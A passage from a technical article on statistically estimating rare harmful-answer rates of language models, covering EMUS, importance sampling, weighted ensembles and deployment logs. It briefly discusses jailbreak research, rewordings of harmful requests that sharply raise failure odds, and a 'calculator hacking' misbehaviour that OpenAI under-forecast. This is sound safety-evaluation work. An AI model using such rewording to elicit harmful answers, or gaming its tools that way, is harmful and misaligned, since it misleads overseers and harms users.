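| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19 ± 0.76% | 2.13 ± 0.72% | ± 0.60% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31 ± 0.07% | 0.57 ± 0.13% | ± 0.16% |

The weighted ensemble came closer to the reference than importance sampling did in all three categories of failure. But in the two more common categories, its results varied about as much as those of direct sampling would have. It appears to have an advantage over direct sampling only in the rarest category, and five runs are too few to measure that advantage well.

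The weighted ensemble also has an advantage when the definition of harm changes after the test. In a second story experiment, Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxicity, which raised the true rate from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Reusing the ensemble's old samples, with bins based on internal activations, gave estimates within about 2 percent of the new rate. Samples from the altered model gave an estimate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, less than half the new rate, because that model had been tuned to the original definition and rarely produced the milder answers that now counted as failures.

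### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Other requirements | Common cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorman and colleagues: umbrella sampling | Continuing from a chosen point | A score that rises gradually towards failure | Chains get stuck in one kind of answer |
| Angell and colleagues: importance sampling | Weights and token probabilities | Examples of the behaviour, to build and tune the altered model | The altered model rarely produces some kinds of failure |
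| Liu and colleagues: weighted ensemble | Continuing from a chosen point, plus internal activations for the best results | A way to sort unfinished answers | Bins mix promising and unpromising answers |

A company testing its own model can use any of these methods. An outside evaluator who can only send text to the model can use only umbrella sampling or a weighted ensemble with bins based on the harm score, and only if the service lets users supply the beginning of an answer. The score-only version did badly on the toxic stories but was competitive with importance sampling on Llama.

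Repeating the test helps expose some of these methods' failures. Chains stuck in different kinds of answer will give different estimates, and poor bins make a weighted ensemble's results vary widely between runs. Repetition is less useful for importance sampling, because every run uses the same altered model and is likely to miss the same answers.

### From one prompt to the whole deployment

Each of these studies estimates r(x) for one prompt or for a list that researchers chose. None estimates the failure rate p, which is the average of r(x) over the deployment distribution π, the prompts that real users send. Angell and colleagues extended their estimates to reworded and unseen requests, but these all came from the same benchmark. They leave estimating failure rates over a realistic distribution of ordinary prompts to future work.

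Better estimates of r(x) improve the estimate of p only to the extent that the randomness comes from the model's answers rather than the choice of prompts. If an evaluator draws n prompts from π and samples one answer to each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is p(1 − p)/n. If the evaluator instead knew r(x) exactly for each prompt, the variance would be Var(r)/n, where Var(r) is the variance of r(x) across prompts.

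If every prompt fails once in a million answers, Var(r) is zero and a single prompt is enough. But if one prompt in a million always fails and the rest never do, Var(r) equals p(1 − p). Knowing r(x) exactly for each sampled prompt then doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed, which is still about 10⁸ for a relative error of 10 percent.

In that second case, the evaluator has to sample the prompts themselves more cleverly. The methods in this section rely on a model that can write new endings to a partial answer in the right proportions, but nobody can stop a user halfway through a message and sample a thousand other ways the same population of users would have finished it.

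## How would EMUS run over prompts whose distribution is written down?

An evaluator who can calculate π(x) for any prompt x can carry out every step of EMUS. No published study appears to have run EMUS over prompts, so the protocol below combines the chemistry method with related work on language models. The mathematics needs little change. The hard part is finding a score that rises steadily with the probability that a prompt makes the model fail.

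### Two ways to write down a distribution

One way to write down a prompt distribution is with a template, which is a sentence with blanks and a probability for each word or phrase that can fill each blank. If the choices are independent, the probability π(x) of a prompt x is the product of their probabilities. For example, a prompt whose three blanks are filled by phrases with probabilities 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01 has a probability of 0.0001.

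The other way is to have a language model, the generator, write the prompts. Then π(x) is the product of the probabilities the generator gives to each token in the prompt, calculated with the settings that produced the prompts. Many generators sample only from the most probable tokens at each step, so a prompt that contains any other token has probability zero.

In both cases, p is the failure rate on prompts from the template or generator. It equals the failure rate in real use only if users send the same prompts in the same proportions.

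### The protocol

1. Choose a score s(x) that rises with the risk of failure and is cheap to compute. Rescale it to run from 0 to 10.
2. Place eleven overlapping windows, centred on the scores 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10. A convenient bias function is a tent, with ψᵢ(x) = 1 − |s(x) − i| when the score is within 1 of the centre i, and 0 otherwise.
3. Run an MCMC chain over prompts in each window. Start in the most ordinary window with prompts drawn from π, and use prompts from each window to start the next.
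4. Have the tested model answer the recorded prompts, and have the harm judge mark each answer.
5. Fill in the overlap matrix. Fᵢⱼ is the average of ψⱼ(x) over the prompts recorded in window i.
6. Solve zF = z for weights that add up to 1.
7. Multiply each window's weight by the share of its answers that failed, and add up the results to get the estimate of p.
8. Repeat the whole calculation from different starting prompts, and use the spread of the estimates to set the error bars.

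The tents add up to 1 at every score, so the final formula needs no further correction. Step 4 needs only one answer per prompt, because the average of h(x, y) over the model's answers y is r(x).

If the score comes from a small separate model, running the chains and computing the weights requires no answers from the tested model. The evaluator can run long chains with little compute, then get the tested model's answers to only some of the prompts, such as every fiftieth.

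Step 8 also needs an upper limit for any window that produces no failures in m independent answers. Every repeat may give zero for such a window, but that doesn't show the window is safe. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its contribution to p is about 3zᵢ/m.

### How to edit a prompt

In step 3, the chain in window i accepts an edit from x to x′ with probability

min{1, [π(x′) ψᵢ(x′) g(x | x′)] / [π(x) ψᵢ(x) g(x′ | x)]},

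where g is again the probability of proposing each edit. Suppose an edit changes one blank from a phrase with probability 0.2 to one with probability 0.002, and the bias function rises from 0.3 to 0.6. If the chain proposes all phrases equally often, the acceptance probability is 0.01 × 2, or 2 percent. An evaluator who left out π would accept the edit every time, and the chain would visit the rare phrase 100 times too often relative to the common one.

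A simpler choice is to redraw the blank from the template's own probabilities. The proposal probabilities then cancel π, and only ψᵢ(x′)/ψᵢ(x) remains.

The same trick works with a generator. The chain cuts the prompt at a random point and the generator writes a new ending, as Dorman and colleagues did with answers. If prompts vary in length and every cutting point is equally likely, the ratio must also be multiplied by the old length divided by the new length.

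Replacing one token in the middle of a prompt takes more work, because the new token changes the probability of everything after it. If the generator proposes the replacement from the text before it, the probabilities at that position cancel in the acceptance ratio. The ratio then depends on the bias function and on how probable the rest of the prompt is after the new token compared with the old one. *BayesPrompt* (2026) describes a Metropolis–Hastings search that replaces tokens this way, but to find readable questions that lead to a chosen answer.

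### An example with six blanks

Suppose a template has six blanks, and each independently gets a dangerous phrase with probability 0.1. The model fails exactly when all six phrases are dangerous, so p is one in a million. The score is the number of dangerous phrases. Each window covers two neighbouring scores, and its bias function is 1 inside the window and 0 outside.

| Dangerous phrases | Probability of the window | Share of its prompts with the higher score |
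|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.886 | 40% |
| 1 or 2 | 0.453 | 22% |
| 2 or 3 | 0.113 | 13% |
| 3 or 4 | 0.016 | 7.7% |
| 4 or 5 | 0.0013 | 4.3% |
| 5 or 6 | 0.000055 | 1.8% |

At each step, the chain picks a blank at random and redraws it. In the last window, a prompt with five dangerous phrases gains a sixth with probability 1/6 × 1/10 = 1/60, and a prompt with six loses one with probability 9/10. In the long run, the chain therefore visits prompts with six dangerous phrases 1/54 as often as prompts with five, which is the ratio of their probabilities under the template.

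Allowing for the correlation between steps, EMUS needs about 18,600 steps per window, or 112,000 in total, to reach a relative error of 10 percent. Direct sampling would need about 100 million prompts.

With a score this simple, the evaluator could calculate the window probabilities by hand and would not need EMUS. EMUS becomes useful when the score comes from a model, so no formula gives the probability of a high score, and high scores are too rare to estimate that probability from a random sample.

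The example also assumes that ordinary prompts never fail, which the evaluator would have to establish. The first window contains 89 percent of all prompts. Even 18,600 independent answers there without a failure could not rule out a contribution to p of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, over 100 times its true value. A score based on the prompt helps find rare prompts, but not rare harmful answers to common prompts.

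To find both, the evaluator can run the chain over prompt-answer pairs and score each pair. If the model writes a new answer after every edit to the prompt, M cancels from the acceptance ratio. The ratio is then the same as before, except that ψᵢ also depends on the answer. The chain should also include steps that keep the prompt and rewrite only the end of the answer. Otherwise, every proposal would replace the whole answer, even one that was nearly harmful. The drawback is that the tested model has to write text at every step.

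### Wu and Hilton's random prompts

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested several estimators on prompts with known probabilities. Wu and Hilton wrote down eight distributions, each drawing its tokens independently. One produced random hexadecimal characters, another English words according to their frequency, and a third produced "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation.

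The models were tiny, with one, two or four layers. The event was that a particular token was the most probable next token. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random prompts for each model and distribution, then selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁹, the reference value is based on only about four occurrences. Each estimator was limited to roughly 65,000 model calls.

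Their Metropolis–Hastings method samples prompts in proportion to π(x) exp(s(x)/T), where s(x) is the raw score the model gives the target token and T sets the strength of the bias. In the language of umbrella sampling, this is a single window. At each step the method does the following:

1. Pick a random position in the prompt.
2. Use the model's gradient to predict how each possible replacement would change the target's score.
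3. Propose a replacement, favouring tokens that are common in the distribution and that should raise the score.
4. Accept or reject it with the Metropolis–Hastings rule.

Importance weights then correct for the biased sampling. A second importance sampling method keeps the tokens independent and raises each token's probability according to its average effect on the target's score.

Two other methods extrapolate from ordinary prompts without finding any that trigger the target. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other splits the model's internal activations into two parts, treats the two parts as independent, and recombines parts from different prompts. The table shows each method's average loss (lower is better) over the eight distributions.

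| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Metropolis–Hastings did best on the two larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in those models. But its estimates were still rough. An estimator gets a loss of 1.5 if it guesses about a quarter of the true probability, or about eleven times the true probability.

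The scores also make the methods look somewhat more accurate than they are, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to known probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeats the comparison with a loss that does not need this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, both importance sampling methods often found no triggering prompt and returned zero. The ranking of the other methods depended on whether the loss penalized underestimates more than overestimates.

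Wu and Hilton report that the way they estimated the weight of their single window hardly mattered, since most of the error came from elsewhere. EMUS's more careful calculation of weights would therefore have helped little by itself. Using a series of windows might have helped the chains reach triggering prompts, but nobody has tested this.

No sampling method helps if failures are impossible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

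### Kim and colleagues' maths problems

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used templates much closer to ordinary text. It turned nine school maths problems into templates in which the names and numbers vary, each producing about 100,000 equally likely problems. The model failed a problem if the most common of its K answers was wrong.

Failures were heavily concentrated. On a problem about juggling balls, 82 percent of failures by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred when one particular fraction was 2/7. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong in a problem about harvesting fruit.

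To exploit this, Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method. It starts with the uniform distribution. In each of ten rounds, it tests a batch of problems and makes the values that appear in failures more common. It then mixes the learned distribution with the original one so that no problem becomes too rare. Finally, it uses importance sampling to estimate the failure rate.

Counting the problems used for learning, the method reduced the number of problems tested by anywhere from nothing to 156-fold. The 156-fold saving occurred with only one combination of model, template and settings, the one with the 35 × 43 error. On every other template, the saving was at most about 17-fold. The method saved almost nothing on one template where Gemini's errors were common and spread out.

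The results depend on the majority vote, which removes occasional errors and leaves the systematic ones. With four answers per vote, the fewest tried, no saving exceeded 6.4-fold. A safety test has to count every harmful answer, including one the model gives once in a thousand attempts at the same prompt, so it cannot use a vote to concentrate failures.

The lowest failure rate the study measured was about 1.7 in 10,000, well above the one in 100,000 implied by the "five nines" in its title. Where the models produced no failures, Kim and colleagues could report only an upper limit on the rate. The learning procedure also needs failures to work, because a batch without any leaves the distribution unchanged.

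EMUS can get past this by moving step by step through prompts that don't fail, but only if the score tracks how close each one is to failure. In the juggling problem, a prompt with the fraction 3/7 may be no closer to failure than one with 1/2, even though most of the failures involve 2/7. If the change is that abrupt, Kim and colleagues' method is the better choice, as long as the first batches contain some failures.

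### Chains that climb towards longer answers

The closest published work to EMUS over prompts is RareTrap, from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026). RareTrap defines a distribution over prompts by drawing 200 random numbers from a bell curve and converting them into 40 tokens with the help of a small language model. MCMC then runs on the numbers, whose density is known. The conversion does not ensure that the tokens form sentences.

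One study measured how often models write extremely long or repetitive answers. Its method starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the longest answers. It runs chains from these to find 900 more prompts whose answers are at least as long as the shortest of those 100, then repeats the selection. The probability that a random prompt's answer reaches the length cutoff falls to a tenth of its previous value with each round.

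For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the first three rounds reached thresholds of 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the last group exceeded the target of 20,000 tokens, which gives a probability of 3.35 × 10⁻⁴ for an answer that long. This took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of random prompts would produce only about one such answer.

In four settings where direct sampling was practical, the average of five runs fell within the direct estimate's 95 percent interval. Eshra and colleagues do not claim that their method is accurate for much rarer events. An evaluator could turn the method into EMUS by replacing its successive thresholds with overlapping windows of answer length.

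Changing the small model that defines the prompt distribution changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The method measures a failure rate for one artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues say it does not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

Answer length is a convenient coordinate because it grows gradually and fully determines whether the event has occurred. *SCARCE* (2026) proposes a related method that uses successive levels to study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. For harmful answers in general, it is much less clear which coordinate to use.

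### Why topic and meaning make poor coordinates

Arranging prompts by subject or meaning, with cookery at one end and weapons at the other, would fail, and an experiment by Angell and colleagues shows why. They had xAI's model Grok-3 rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways. The rewrites used no tricks to get around safety training and mostly kept the meaning, like different users asking for the same thing. The researchers then used importance sampling to estimate the failure probability of every version.

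One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The table compares the original with the rewrite most likely to get a harmful answer from each model.

| Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

The smallest of these probabilities are too low to confirm by direct sampling, and picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to exaggerate the difference. But the effect also appeared in a direct test on 100 of the requests. When Llama answered each original wording 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer for 11 percent of the requests, compared with 61 percent for the worst rewrites.

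All these versions have the same topic and almost the same meaning, so they would fall in the same window. EMUS needs prompts with the same score to have similar failure probabilities, and here they differ by a factor of up to two million. Suppose most wordings in a window fail about once in ten million answers, but one in 10,000 fails 28 percent of the time. The window's failure rate is then about 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, and nearly all of it comes from the rare wording. A sample of 1,000 independent prompts would miss that wording about 90 percent of the time, and the estimate for the window would almost certainly be zero.

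Narrower windows would not solve this, because a score based on meaning cannot separate prompts that mean the same thing. Within each window, the chain would find failures only by chance, as direct sampling does.

A better score would track the logarithm of r(x), the prompt's own failure probability. Llama's two wordings differ in r(x) by a factor of more than a million, so a logarithmic scale leaves room for several windows between them. If the score tracked r(x) on an ordinary scale from 0 to 1, almost every prompt would fall into the lowest window.

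Estimating r(x) by importance sampling at every step would take far too much computation, since Angell and colleagues used hundreds of answers per prompt. The evaluator could instead use the probability that the model begins its answer with a refusal, which takes less computation to get from the token probabilities. Another possible substitute is how strongly each prompt activates a "refusal direction" inside the model. Angell and colleagues found this direction by comparing a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and used it to build their altered models.

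The evaluator probably needs two coordinates, one for how likely the model is to comply and one for how harmful a compliant answer would be. The first is not enough because the model will almost never refuse a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe. Ten windows along each coordinate would make a grid of 100 windows, which is manageable.

Another option is to train a model to predict failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a prompt's observable features help predict its failure probability. If so, a ranking learned from a few answers per prompt could identify prompts that have not failed yet but would fail under more testing. A score trained this way would still need examples of the prompts most likely to fail, so the evaluator might have to retrain it as the chains reach new kinds of failure, then collect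 fresh samples for the final estimate.

Before running EMUS, the evaluator can test any of these scores by rewriting the same request in many ways, estimating r(x) for each version, and checking whether the score rises and falls with r(x). If versions with nearly equal scores differ a thousandfold in failure probability, the score is missing something important. The evaluator can also check whether some versions fall between the safest and the most dangerous. If every small edit either changes nothing or leads directly to failure, the chains will have no intermediate prompts to move through.

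## What breaks when the prompts come from real users?

When the prompts come from real users, EMUS fails at the step of sampling inside the rare windows. Deciding whether to keep an edited prompt requires knowing how probable it is compared with the old one, and nobody has a formula for this for messages that people type. The rest of the calculation would work unchanged if someone could supply correctly sampled prompts from those windows.

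### Which steps need π(x)

The table goes through the eight steps of the protocol for prompts with a known distribution.

| Step | What the evaluator uses | Needs π(x)? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a score | The text of the prompts | No |
| 2. Place the windows | The range of scores | No |
| 3. Run a chain in each window | The ratio π(x′)/π(x) for every edit | Yes |
| 4. Collect and judge answers | The tested model and the harm judge | No |
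| 5. Fill in the overlap matrix | Averages of the bias functions over the sampled prompts | No |
| 6. Solve zF = z | The overlap matrix | No |
| 7. Combine weights and failure shares | The results of steps 4 and 6 | No |
| 8. Repeat from other starting prompts | All the steps above | Yes, for step 3 |

Steps 5 to 7 use only averages over the windows' samples, and those averages are correct only if each sample contains prompts in the right proportions. An error in step 3 therefore affects the final result.

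Suppose the chain holds the prompt "How do I get wasps out of my loft?" and proposes changing "loft" to "attic". The score stays the same, and the reverse edit is equally likely to be proposed. If users send the "attic" version a third as often, the chain should accept the edit a third of the time. The evaluator needs to know this ratio, but a log of ten million messages probably contains neither sentence.

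Leaving π out of the acceptance rule would make things worse, because the chain would treat all strings with the same score as equally probable. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different strings of 20 tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish, so the chain would soon drift into text that no user would send.

Common windows don't need a chain. The evaluator can go through the log and keep each prompt with a probability proportional to ψᵢ(x), which gives a sample in the right proportions. A log of ten million prompts supplies about a million for a window that holds 10 percent of the traffic. But the evaluator wanted EMUS for the rare windows, and the same log probably supplies none for a window that holds one prompt in a hundred million.

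### Three kinds of access to a distribution

What an evaluator can do depends on the kind of access to the prompt distribution:

- **A formula** returns π(x) for any prompt, at least up to a constant factor. The chain can then try any edit. Templates provide this, and the guarantee that Lee and colleagues proved for EMUS assumes it.
- **A restartable generator** can continue any partial prompt in the right proportions. The evaluator doesn't need to know the probabilities, because they cancel when the generator itself writes the new ending, as they did for the answers that Dorman and colleagues sampled.
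- **A finite sample** is a list of prompts that came from the distribution. The evaluator can count, filter and average them, but can't look up the probability of a new prompt or ask for more prompts like a rare one.

A language model that writes prompts can offer all three, whereas real users provide only a finite sample. That sample grows every day in a busy service, but the evaluator still can't get more of the rare messages on demand.

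Shirts and Chodera didn't need a formula for their DNA because an optical trap pulled the molecule into rare shapes. A company can filter the messages it receives, but it has no similar way to make users send the rare ones more often.

Lee and colleagues review the theory of sampling with "advice", meaning extra information about the target distribution, and count a few samples from the target as a strong form of it. A Markov chain that starts from such samples can draw new ones efficiently, but it has to evaluate the target's density at each step. A traffic log can supply the starting samples, but the chain can't be run because nobody has a formula for the density of real users' prompts.

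The evaluator has three obvious ways around the problem: fit a probability distribution to the logged prompts, replace the users with a prompt generator, or try to get the users to start again.

### Treating the log as the distribution

If the log contains N prompts, the evaluator could give each entry a probability of 1/N and every prompt outside the log a probability of zero. This distribution, π̂, is an explicit density, so the evaluator can now run all eight steps. The chain has to jump from one logged prompt to another, because an edited prompt would nearly always fall outside the log.

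The trouble is that EMUS now measures the log. Its derivation holds for any distribution, so π̂ can replace π in every line. The windows become ψᵢ(x)π̂(x), rescaled to add up to 1. By the consistency proof of Dinner and colleagues, the estimate then converges to the average failure probability over π̂, which is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ r(xₙ), summed over the N logged prompts.

Neither the bias functions nor the number of windows appears in this expression.

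The earlier example with four cells shows the windows dropping out. The true probabilities were 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001. Suppose a log of 1,000 prompts happens to contain 903, 86, 9 and 2 from the four cells. The three windows then contain 989, 95 and 11 logged prompts. With perfect sampling from the log, EMUS finds window weights in exactly those proportions, and cell 4 makes up 2/11 of the last window. The estimate for cell 4 is

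11 × (2/11) / 1,000 = 0.002.

This is cell 4's share of the log, and it is twice the true value. Counting the two prompts would have given the same answer.

How close p̂ comes to p was settled when the company collected the log. Suppose that the logged prompts are independent draws from π and that each prompt either always fails or never fails. Then p̂ is the share of logged prompts that fail, which has the same relative error as direct sampling with N trials:

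relative error of p̂ ≈ 1/√(Np).

Adding windows or running longer chains brings the EMUS estimate closer to p̂, but it doesn't bring p̂ closer to p.

With N = 10⁷ and p = 10⁻⁷, the log contains one failing prompt on average. It contains none 37 percent of the time, and EMUS then converges to zero. It contains exactly one another 37 percent of the time, and the estimate is right by luck. In the remaining 26 percent, the estimate is at least twice the true rate. The evaluator cannot tell from a single log which of these has happened.

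A very large service can estimate lower failure rates. With 2.5 billion messages a day and p = 10⁻⁷, one day's traffic would contain about 250 failing prompts, giving a relative error of 6 percent. The same difficulty returns at p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, when a day's traffic again contains one failing prompt on average.

This limit applies when failures come from rare prompts, but not when they come from rare answers to more common prompts. For example, p is 10⁻⁷ if one prompt in 10,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a failure and the rest never fail. A log of ten million prompts then contains about 1,000 that can fail, and p̂ is typically within about 3 percent of p. More generally, if a share s of prompts have the same failure probability and the rest never fail, the relative error of p̂ is about 1/√(Ns).

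In that situation the log is good enough, and the evaluator's task is to find the rare failures among the answers, where the methods for a fixed prompt can help. But the evaluator doesn't know s. Even if exhaustive testing showed that no logged prompt could ever fail, by the rule of three a group of prompts that always fail could still make up as much as 3/N of the traffic.

EMUS on a log can still save trials, since the evaluator needn't test every logged prompt. Stratified sampling of the log saves the same trials and is simpler, because the evaluator can find each stratum's weight by counting the logged prompts in it.

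The evaluator could also smooth the log by giving some probability to near-copies of the logged prompts. The limit of 1/√(Np) would then no longer apply, but the new prompts in the rare windows would come from the smoothing rule instead of from users, so their proportions would be a guess.

### Filling the rare windows with substitute prompts

A safety team can get enough prompts for the rare windows by writing them or having a language model generate them, but the proportions of different kinds of prompts may differ from those in real use.

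Suppose a rare stratum contains two types of prompt. Type A makes up 1 percent of it and fails once in 100 answers. Type B makes up the other 99 percent and fails once in 100,000. The true failure rate of the stratum is

0.01 × 10⁻² + 0.99 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

A generator that produces equal numbers of each type gives

0.5 × 10⁻² + 0.5 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 5.0 × 10⁻³,

which is about 45 times too high. The result would look trustworthy, since 10,000 trials would produce about 50 failures and a calculated relative error of only 14 percent. A generator that never produces type A would be wrong in the other direction, with an estimate eleven times too low.

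The bias functions can't correct this if both types have the same score. An evaluator who knew about the two types could reweight them by their true shares, but would have to get those shares from a log, which has too few prompts in a rare window to estimate them.

Wrong proportions also distort the overlap matrix. When windows lie in a row, EMUS in effect multiplies the ratios of neighbouring weights along the row. Suppose the generator produces too many high-scoring prompts in every window, making each ratio 1.5 times too large. The weight of the seventh window relative to the first is then too large by a factor of 1.5⁶, or about 11. If that window is also the stratum in the example, the two errors multiply, and its contribution to p is roughly 500 times too high.

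Ordinary sampling errors accumulate more slowly because they partly cancel. Six independent errors, each equally likely to multiply or divide by 1.5, typically combine to a factor of about 2.7. Sampling errors also shrink as the sample grows, but a generator's errors don't, and they may well all be in the same direction, for instance if the generator makes requests more blatant than real users do in every window.

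Lee and colleagues use a bound on how far such errors can spread. If every entry that links two windows is correct to within a factor of c, the weights of L windows are correct to within a factor of c²ᴸ, which is about 290 for seven windows and c = 1.5. This worst-case bound may be too pessimistic for grids. Another estimator, which multiplies ratios along a path between windows, has a guarantee that depends on the length of the longest path instead of the number of windows. A 50 by 50 grid has 2,500 windows, but a path needs at most 98 steps between neighbours. Whether EMUS has a similar guarantee is an open question.

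Their proof also gives an idea of how good a substitute would have to be. Suppose there are seven windows, the overlaps between neighbours are all at least 0.045, and the evaluator wants the weights to be correct to within about 10 percent. The proof guarantees this if the probabilities of prompts within a window have a root-mean-square relative error of no more than about 0.04 percent. The generator in the example with types A and B is off by about 490 percent, more than 10,000 times as much. A looser match might work in practice, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

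Real prompts can also mislead if they are chosen for being difficult. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new model. One used a uniform sample of users' conversations, and the other used "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold, the uniform sample predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the challenging prompts 7 times, about what chance would give.

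Language models that simulate users also get the proportions of user behaviours wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) had 24 models re-enact real conversations about coding and writing from WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. They sorted the real and simulated conversations into 500 clusters of similar user behaviour, then compared the share of conversations in each cluster using a divergence score that is zero when the shares match.

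| Compared with the real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |

The two best general-purpose models in the test, which dates from May 2026, resembled real users most in what they asked for and the background they supplied. They did worse on style, such as tone and length. This is a serious weakness for safety testing, because a request's failure probability can depend heavily on its wording. Newer models may do better.

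The task was also easier than filling a rare window, because each model received a summary of what the real user had wanted and so didn't have to reproduce the mix of goals. The scores cover all the conversations together, so they mostly reflect common behaviour and show little about the rare kinds.

There is also no simple correction factor for simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones, and brought out different kinds of failure than human users did. Neither study measured rare harmful answers,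 but an evaluator correcting for simulation errors like these would need to know whether they raise or lower the estimated failure rate in each window.

### Restarting users halfway through a message

Liu and colleagues used a weighted ensemble for answers. This method needs no formula or substitute, but it relies on restarting the writer, and a real user finishes each message only once.

The log is a partial replacement, because the evaluator can pick an ending from the logged messages that share an opening. Thousands of messages may begin with "How do I clean", but an opening of ten or fifteen words will often belong to a single message, so restarting from it always gives the same text. If the evaluator always matches the full opening and picks endings as often as they occur in the log, the finished prompts follow π̂ exactly, and the result is again the log's own average, with the same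 relative error.

Matching only the last few words of the opening would produce new combinations, as would having a language model write the endings. But both methods replace the users with a generator, so each kind of prompt appears as often as the generator produces it, rather than as often as users send it. Paying people to finish the messages has a similar problem, because they aren't the people who would have begun them.

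### Conversations depend on the model

A prompt includes the earlier conversation, and the tested model wrote half of that. If a user sends a message m₁, gets an answer a₁ and then sends a second message m₂, the probability of everything the model reads before its second answer is

π(m₁, a₁, m₂) = u(m₁) M(a₁ | m₁) u(m₂ | m₁, a₁),

where u stands for the probability that users send each message. The evaluator can calculate M but not u.

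It might seem that a chain could at least rewrite the model's part, since the model is restartable. Suppose the model writes a new first answer a₁′. The M factors cancel, but the ratio

u(m₂ | m₁, a₁′) / u(m₂ | m₁, a₁)

remains in the acceptance rule, because the user might have replied differently to the new answer. If the old answer was a refusal and m₂ is "Please, it's for a novel", the message makes little sense after an answer that complied. So even an edit to the model's own words requires a formula for the users.

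Two models with the same users have different deployment distributions. For example, a new model that refuses less often will receive fewer pleas to reconsider and more follow-up questions. Even a large log recorded with the old model therefore has the wrong mix of prompts for estimating how often the new one fails.

Williams and colleagues simulate only the next answer in a recorded conversation, so their method may miss how users and the model adapt to each other over several turns. To measure how much this matters for common behaviours, they had GPT-5.4 write answers in conversations recorded with GPT-5.2 and in its own, then compared the rates of misbehaviour. They estimate that, with an otherwise perfect simulation, the largest error for any of their 20 categories would have been about 2.5-fold. In preliminary experiments, simulating more than one turn brought no meaningful improvement.

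That is encouraging, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related models, and the categories were common enough to count. A failure that appears only after users adapt to the new model's behavior could be missing from the old log.

OpenAI's largest forecasting error was for a behaviour it calls calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 occurrences per 100,000 answers, but the rate after release was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the live service. The prompt also includes the results that the model's tools return, so an evaluator has to reproduce those in the right proportions too.

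### Users change

Users' messages change from month to month even if the model stays the same, because school terms, elections and news events affect what people ask. Williams and colleagues found that using the most recent conversations reduced the error from outdated ones. They also note that conversations from a longer period may give broader coverage and be more robust to seasonal changes. The choice is awkward for rare failures, because an evaluator who needs a hundred million prompts may have to go back months to collect them, and the older ones will come from a somewhat different population.

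A log may also leave out part of the current traffic. The log in that study excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The formula 1/√(Np) doesn't include the resulting error, and a larger log with the same exclusions wouldn't reduce it.

To test how well a log from one population can stand in for another, OpenAI compared rates of undesirable behaviour on WildChat with rates in its own traffic, and reported the results on its alignment blog. The categories it compared had frequencies spanning four orders of magnitude. In 95 percent of cases, the WildChat rate was within a factor of about 11 of the rate in OpenAI's traffic. That is accurate enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 messages from one that occurs once in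 a million, but not to show whether a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one, unless the errors for the two models happen to be nearly the same.

### Attackers look for the failures

For ordinary users, it is reasonable to treat π as fixed for a few weeks and to assume that whether a message makes the model fail doesn't affect whether people send it. Attackers violate this assumption because they try different prompts until one works and then keep using it.

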